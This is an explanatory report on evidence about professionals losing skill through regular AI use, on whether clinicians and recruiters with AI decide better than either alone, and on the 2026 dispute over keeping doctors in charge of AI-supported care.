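A professional can recognise a wrong recommendation, biased or not, only if she can judge the case without the software. Regular use may weaken that ability, because she gets less practice at the part of the job the software does. If it does, she will notice fewer of the software's mistakes and so have less reason to take any of the work back.

Researchers call the loss of professional skill through regular use of AI "deskilling". A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill, and she may also learn something false from it and keep applying it. Researchers can test for deskilling by comparing professionals' unaided work before and after they start using AI. Trainees have no earlier skill to measure, so researchers have to compare them with others who train without AI.

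A loss of skill may hardly show while the software is running. Suppose software marks 90 of every 100 polyps (growths in the bowel), and an endoscopist, a doctor who examines the bowel with a camera, finds 70 on her own. If she also finds seven of the ten that the software misses, the total is 97. If her own rate falls to 50%, she finds five of those ten, and the total is still 95. But if a cyberattack shuts the software down, she will find only 50 polyps instead of 70.

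### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while the doctors got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

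The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change.

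### Whether AI caused the fall

The study had no comparison group of centres that worked without AI throughout. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered detection.

The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, when about half were done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier schedule may have left the doctors tired or short of time. But Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may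 have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies did. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for polyps, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

The suspension also makes it more likely that the two groups of patients differed. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and the analysis could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

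The colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. This is puzzling because the same software had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Or perhaps the doctors had become less careful even when using the software, which only partly made up for this. If so, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because using AI has already made the doctors worse without it.

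The fall was uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. The fall was also larger at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the combined rate for the four centres had been unusually high that autumn.

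Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is similar. They think people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Doctors who have only become less attentive could recover by looking more carefully, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

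### Results from Norway and Japan

At least two studies besides the Polish one have measured whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI, although *Augmentation or erosion?* counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

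| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. But the experienced group's confidence interval includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention. If so, they had delegated nothing to it and had no reason to lose skill.

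Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half of a hospital's endoscopy rooms and followed 53 endoscopists for three years. These doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline. It rose among those who started at 25% or higher and stayed about the same among the others. However, the experience they gained over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. The team also included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes. The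 editorial wrongly attributes the decline in the Polish study mainly to less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced.

Doctors may also miss the lesions that matter most even when their overall detection rate holds steady. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East note that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers report 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They think a difference between the patients is the more likely explanation, because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and AI mainly helps with smaller growths. They also think the studies of deskilling differ too much to support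 a firm conclusion.

### Trainees who learn with AI

AI that marks polyps on the screen could teach trainees what a polyp looks like by showing them many examples, or it could teach them to wait for the mark. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that the software could become a crutch, hiding a trainee's lack of skill until the software is taken away. Trials in which trainees find more adenomas with AI can't settle whether the trainees are learning, because they don't show what the trainees can do alone.

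*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared six newly qualified endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI and three without. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did independently and without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

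Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more carefully. If so, the alerts helped them acquire a skill rather than preventing them from acquiring it. But the comparison is between three doctors and three others who were not randomly assigned, so one or two talented doctors could account for much of the difference. Including 6,000 patients makes each doctor's rate more precise, but it can't show whether the training caused the difference between the doctors.

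The inexperienced Norwegians, who had each done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps while the AI was on but showed no lasting benefit. Their rate seems to have risen from 31.9% to 36.3% mainly because three doctors with low rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. When the researchers accounted for who had done each colonoscopy, the improvement almost disappeared. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so these doctors might have been expected to improve anyway. The study can't show whether AI slowed that improvement or the doctors had little room to improve.

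### Right answers with wrong reasons

A trainee can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct recommendation. Suppose software correctly diagnoses heart failure from a chest X-ray but bases its explanation on a feature unrelated to the disease. Later tests confirm the diagnosis, which gives a junior doctor reason to believe the explanation too. She may then look for the same feature in her next patient.

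Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* with 160 Americans recruited online. Participants had to decide whether buildings were Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, a task most of them probably knew little about. Each participant classified six photographs alone, then 12 more, then another six alone. For the middle 12, one group had no help and the other three had AI advice that was always correct. Of those three groups, one got no explanation with the advice, one got a correct explanation, and one got an incorrect explanation that pointed to features visible in the photograph but linked them to the wrong style.

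Incorrect explanations from the AI made participants worse at classifying buildings, both while it was helping them and on their own afterwards. Participants also gave poorer descriptions of the three architectural styles. This happened even though they could open a correct description of each style at any time during the assisted round.

The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show how long the harm lasts. All 12 explanations given to that group were wrong, which would be unusual in a working system. An experienced radiologist would know enough to reject many false explanations, so the result is more relevant to trainees and to professionals working outside their speciality, such as an emergency physician who uses AI to read an unfamiliar kind of scan. For them, an occasional false explanation might do less harm than 12 in a row, or it might be harder to notice among the correct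 ones.

### Why a recruiter's loss of skill is hard to detect

None of these studies included recruiters, and a similar study would be hard to run in hiring. A laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma, so researchers can calculate each endoscopist's detection rate. They can't calculate an equivalent rate for recruiters, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

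Suppose a recruiter used to find and hire two good applicants a month among those with low ratings. After a year with the software, he no longer reads those resumes closely and fills the two places from the top of the list. If the new hires do equally well, the employer's records will show no decline, even though he has become worse at recognising an unusual but suitable applicant. This harms only the people he rejects.

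Some loss of skill might not matter. Fixed rules usually combine information about applicants better than recruiters do, so an employer could leave that part to software. The employer could then concentrate on preserving recruiters' ability to collect the information, since the software can only use what has been collected.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, make a similar argument for medicine. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a delegated task less and pay more attention to others, such as deciding what to do about a polyp. They consider this harmful only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI is absent or wrong. But they go too far in claiming that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. It found that doctors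 detected fewer adenomas, not that they had become better at anything else.

### Remedies tested and untested

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. Most proposals follow from the idea that people keep a skill by using it.

The most commonly recommended safeguard is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for qualified doctors, in routine work or simulations. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, recommend it for trainees. But the Polish endoscopists did about half their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors had a similar arrangement and showed no decline. Practice may work better if doctors also learn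 what they missed, for instance by running the software on a recording afterwards, but neither study tested this.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice would give people practice on every case. Researchers have tested the immediate effects of this and other kinds of cognitive forcing on decisions. Those experiments don't show whether people who work this way for a year become better at judging cases without AI than people who don't. The method also suits some jobs better than others. A radiologist can easily read a scan before turning on the AI's marks, but an endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice.

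Periodic testing can reveal a loss of skill but doesn't prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, which would expose the kind of decline that the software hides in the example of the 100 polyps. This would be slow for an individual doctor, because a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 800 after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. A test using recorded examinations with known answers could give a result sooner, because every doctor would see the same polyps. Similarly, an employer could give recruiters the same set of resumes without ratings each year and check whether they still find the relevant facts.

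To find out whether AI causes deskilling and whether a remedy works, researchers would need to randomise the professionals as well as the patients. Some endoscopists would use AI for several months, some would use it with regular unaided practice and feedback, and some would work without it. All would then take the same test without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would spend one period with AI and another without it. The gap between the periods would need to be long enough for any effect of the first to wear off, and nobody yet knows how long that takes.

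## Whether people with AI decide better than people or AI alone

To learn whether doctors with AI decide better than either alone, a hospital would need to record how well its doctors perform with and without AI, and how often the AI is right when nobody reviews its answers. Without the last measurement, the hospital could learn whether AI helps its doctors, but not whether the AI would do better without them.

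### Augmentation and synergy

An AI system augments a person if the person decides better with it than without it. The two together show synergy if they decide better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these terms and points out that many studies test only for augmentation.

Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than its user. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that the user could improve just by following every recommendation, but that the only reasons to involve a person would then be legal or ethical. In the invented example of 100 scans, the AI augmented the radiologist, but there was no synergy because the AI alone did better than the two together.

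Which of these matters depends on the choice a hospital or employer faces. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, augmentation may be enough to justify buying the software. A screening programme considering letting software clear normal mammograms on its own needs to know whether its human readers add anything.

### When the combination beats both

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in many fields. They measured each effect in standard deviations to combine results from different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

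| Person with AI, compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

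People did clearly better with AI than without it. The effect size was 0.64, which means that the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people working alone. But on average, people with AI did slightly worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

The results varied widely, and chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Much depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people sorted pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time, their accuracy rose from 55% to 69%, which was still lower than the AI's alone.

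Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but ordinary reluctance to take advice could produce a similar pattern, because favouring your own judgement works well only if you are the better judge. Suppose that in both tasks people keep 85% of their correct answers when the AI is wrong and accept 40% of its corrections, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would get about 83% right on the birds, which beats both people alone and AI alone, and about 66% on the reviews, which doesn't beat both.

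Clinical and hiring decisions mostly belong to the category of tasks in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect this is because the person and the AI usually each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses the final answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better. Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant.

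The comparison is a little unfair to the combination, which has to beat whichever of the person and the AI scored higher alone. If the two are about equally good, the higher score in a given experiment was probably due partly to luck. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same studies and criticises the experiments for a different reason, that they paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, because people can learn which recommendations to doubt only by finding out which ones were wrong. Recruiters seldom find out, so they have little chance to learn this.

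Clinical studies have found similar results. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 of them, and Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports what appear to be their main results: clinicians did seven percentage points better with AI than alone, but fewer than half of the combinations beat both the clinician and the AI working alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case over to the other.

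*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 121 of which reported some benefit from AI. But of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also measured the AI alone. The other 31 could show that clinicians did better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

### Physicians with language models

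In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American physicians at the end of 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave points for the three most likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

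The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial therefore didn't show that people score higher with GPT-4 than without it, although it doesn't rule out a useful gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That 92% comes from three attempts at the same six cases, and GPT-4's 16-point lead over the unaided doctors has an interval of 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 beforehand, whereas the doctors had to write their own, and more than half of them had never used it or used it less than once a month. The marking may also have favoured the AI, because a language model can list evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor with six cases and an hour may leave some out. Goh and colleagues warn that the result does not support diagnosis without a doctor, because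 clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this result comes from an early model and doctors who were mostly new to it. Later trials have had better results, even with the same model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may account for some of the gain. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the doctors with GPT-4 did as well as the chatbot alone.

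Goh and colleagues' result also prompted *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial in which Everett and colleagues gave doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. In a much smaller study, *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians judging five cases averaged 29.0 points without AI and 33.6 with it. The AI alone averaged 33.8.

In the later studies, physicians with AI did better than physicians alone and about as well as the AI alone. They seem to have adopted more of the AI's good answers than physicians in the first trial did, but they didn't correct enough of its bad ones to do better than it.

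### From test cases to patients

Higher scores on written cases don't show that patients do better, but screening trials come closer to showing this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

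Finding more cancers doesn't help if the extra ones are harmless and the dangerous ones are still missed. The researchers therefore counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial could rule out an increase of more than about 18% with AI support. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

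In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not track whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a Kenyan trial that did try to measure whether patients recovered. The trial covered nearly 10,000 consultations at 16 primary care clinics, where clinical officers see patients on their own. In half of the consultations, GPT-4o read the officer's notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red light. One officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. After a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, she heard an unusual sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

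Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the AI. But they saw only the notes, and the AI also pointed out gaps in them, so some officers may have written down more of what they did without doing anything different.

Treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that didn't clear up, were 23% less common with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether patients benefited. Suppose 100 of 5,000 patients had a treatment failure without AI and 77 of 5,000 with it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 25 in either direction between groups of that size. Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial, says it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

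Whether clinicians with AI decide better than clinicians or AI alone depends partly on whether they act on its advice. *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, by Sofi, describes an earlier study of the same tool, covering nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, but at first clinicians ignored more than 35% of the most serious warnings, and managers had to coach them and track the alerts they ignored. Two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had followed the alerts. Clinicians with the tool also spent about 16 minutes on each patient instead of 13, and a busy clinic may not have the extra time.

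### Finalists chosen with AI interview reports

The best recent hiring experiments use a later interview as their outcome. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI system that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report rating their skills. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the recruitment platform that owns the system.

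In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job all took the AI interview. For a random half of them, recruiters saw only the resume and an automated resume score. For the other half, they also saw the interview report. A hiring manager who didn't know which half each applicant was in then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the finalists whose reports the recruiters had seen, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. Because there were only 140 finalists, the difference of 17.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

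In the second experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software engineer job either to the usual hiring process or to one that began with an invitation to the AI interview. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group, and the pass rates of 54% and 34% correspond to 19 and 12 people. The gap of seven people could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but it became statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the finalists (p = 0.03).

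The report probably helped because it gave recruiters information they couldn't get from the resume. About 21% of the applicants who completed the AI interview in the second experiment listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no ability. A software developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings. By contrast, most systems that rate resumes only give recruiters a second opinion on a document they already have.

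The AI didn't choose the finalists by itself in either experiment, so the experiments can't show synergy. They also don't show that the finalists would do the job better, because an interview only predicts performance. Someone who talks well about programming may do well in interviews with both the AI and the hiring manager, then write poor software or leave after a month. Two interviews that measure the same skill will give similar results whether or not the job requires that skill. Aka and colleagues had no data on recruits' productivity or how long they stayed.

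The pass rates also exclude applicants who dropped out. Three quarters of those invited to the AI interview never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. Those who completed it may have been more motivated, which could explain part of the second result. Aka and colleagues cite another experiment by Avery and colleagues (2026), in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number of people who continued their applications by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. An employer that lost its best applicants could still see a high pass rate among those who remained.

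Aka and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit, because resumes reveal least about junior applicants. In the platform's past data, a statistical model without the report had a 62% chance of ranking a junior applicant who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the report raised this to 79%. For more senior jobs, it raised the figure only from 78% to 86%. Experiments like Jabarian and Henkel's (2025), which used a similar AI interviewer to recruit for customer service, can test whether the benefit extends to other kinds of work.

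### The dispute over keeping doctors involved

On 14 August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay arguing that doctors who supervise AI may soon make care worse. Its writers are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai (Advisory Board, 2026). They expect AI to be ready to handle some, and perhaps many, real medical tasks alone by 2030.

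Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It predicts that the gap will grow, because AI is improving and doctors who rely on it may lose skill. Once AI is consistently better than people, the essay argues, a person who tries to correct it will on balance add mistakes.

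The American Medical Association (AMA) disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations and that some contradict its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a report in *Wired*. He also pointed to a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, in which most patients had trouble getting the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA published its own framework in August, in which it insists that doctors remain central to care. The AMA also accepts in the framework that technology can take over some clinical work, and it wants physicians to help decide which.

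The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues agrees with the claim that when AI outperforms people, combining the two produces worse results than AI alone. But that finding is an average across experiments with all kinds of participants, and in later trials with physicians, the combination roughly matched the AI. The prediction that using AI erodes skill is also uncertain, since endoscopists' detection without AI fell in Poland but not clearly in Norway or Japan.

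Whyte is right that simulations are weak evidence about patients, but the same objection applies to the trials in which doctors benefited from AI, because those trials also used written cases. The *Nature* paper addresses a different question, whether patients can manage with a chatbot and no professional help. It does suggest, though, that an AI's score on a well-prepared summary overstates how well it would do with a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

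AI has continued to improve since the trials with GPT-4. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that OpenAI's o1 model correctly diagnosed 67% of 76 emergency patients on arrival, compared with 50% to 55% for doctors given the same written information. A doctor on the ward could also see the patients, which the AI couldn't. In some narrow tasks, AI already works alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a system examined the eyes of 900 people with diabetes without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87% of those with diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

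Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, accepts more of its forecast than the AMA does. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will eventually be able to make sense of a messy real case, but thinks that patients will still value what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Comparing diagnostic scores cannot settle that disagreement. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, accepts that doctors could harm patients by overriding AI. He also acknowledges that the essay's writers profit from AI companies, but says that such conflicts of interest are common in the journal.

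### Why overriding gets riskier as the AI improves

Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's recommendations. She corrects half of the wrong ones but also replaces 5% of the right ones with wrong answers. The table shows the results for 100 cases as the AI becomes more accurate and these two rates stay the same.

| AI alone right | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Right in the end | Overrides that were justified |
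|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 4 | 86 | 71% |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 | 53% |
| 95 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 92.75 | 34% |
| 99 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 94.55 | 9% |

As the AI improves, the doctor's decisions with its help keep getting better. But once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time, her decisions are less accurate than the AI's alone. This happens even if her judgement stays the same, because she has fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more right ones to wrongly override.

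As the AI improved, she would probably catch less than half of its errors. Developers can most easily find and fix the obvious ones, such as a dose that would suit an adult but not a child. The remaining errors are more likely to come from cases where the evidence is misleading, and it may mislead her too. She would also see fewer mistakes to learn from and have less reason to look for them. If the AI was right 95% of the time and she caught only a fifth of its errors, 91.25% of the final decisions would be right.

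Counting correct decisions gives every mistake equal weight. With the 95% system and her original catch rate, she corrects 2.5 errors and adds 4.75. Her review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are, on average, at least twice as harmful as the ones she adds. For example, stopping a fatal dose prevents more harm than a few unnecessary blood tests cause.

She could also become more selective as the AI improves, and override it only when she has information the AI lacks. If she still catches half of the 95% system's errors, she can override at most about one in 38 of its correct recommendations without lowering its accuracy. For the 99% system, the limit is about one in 200.
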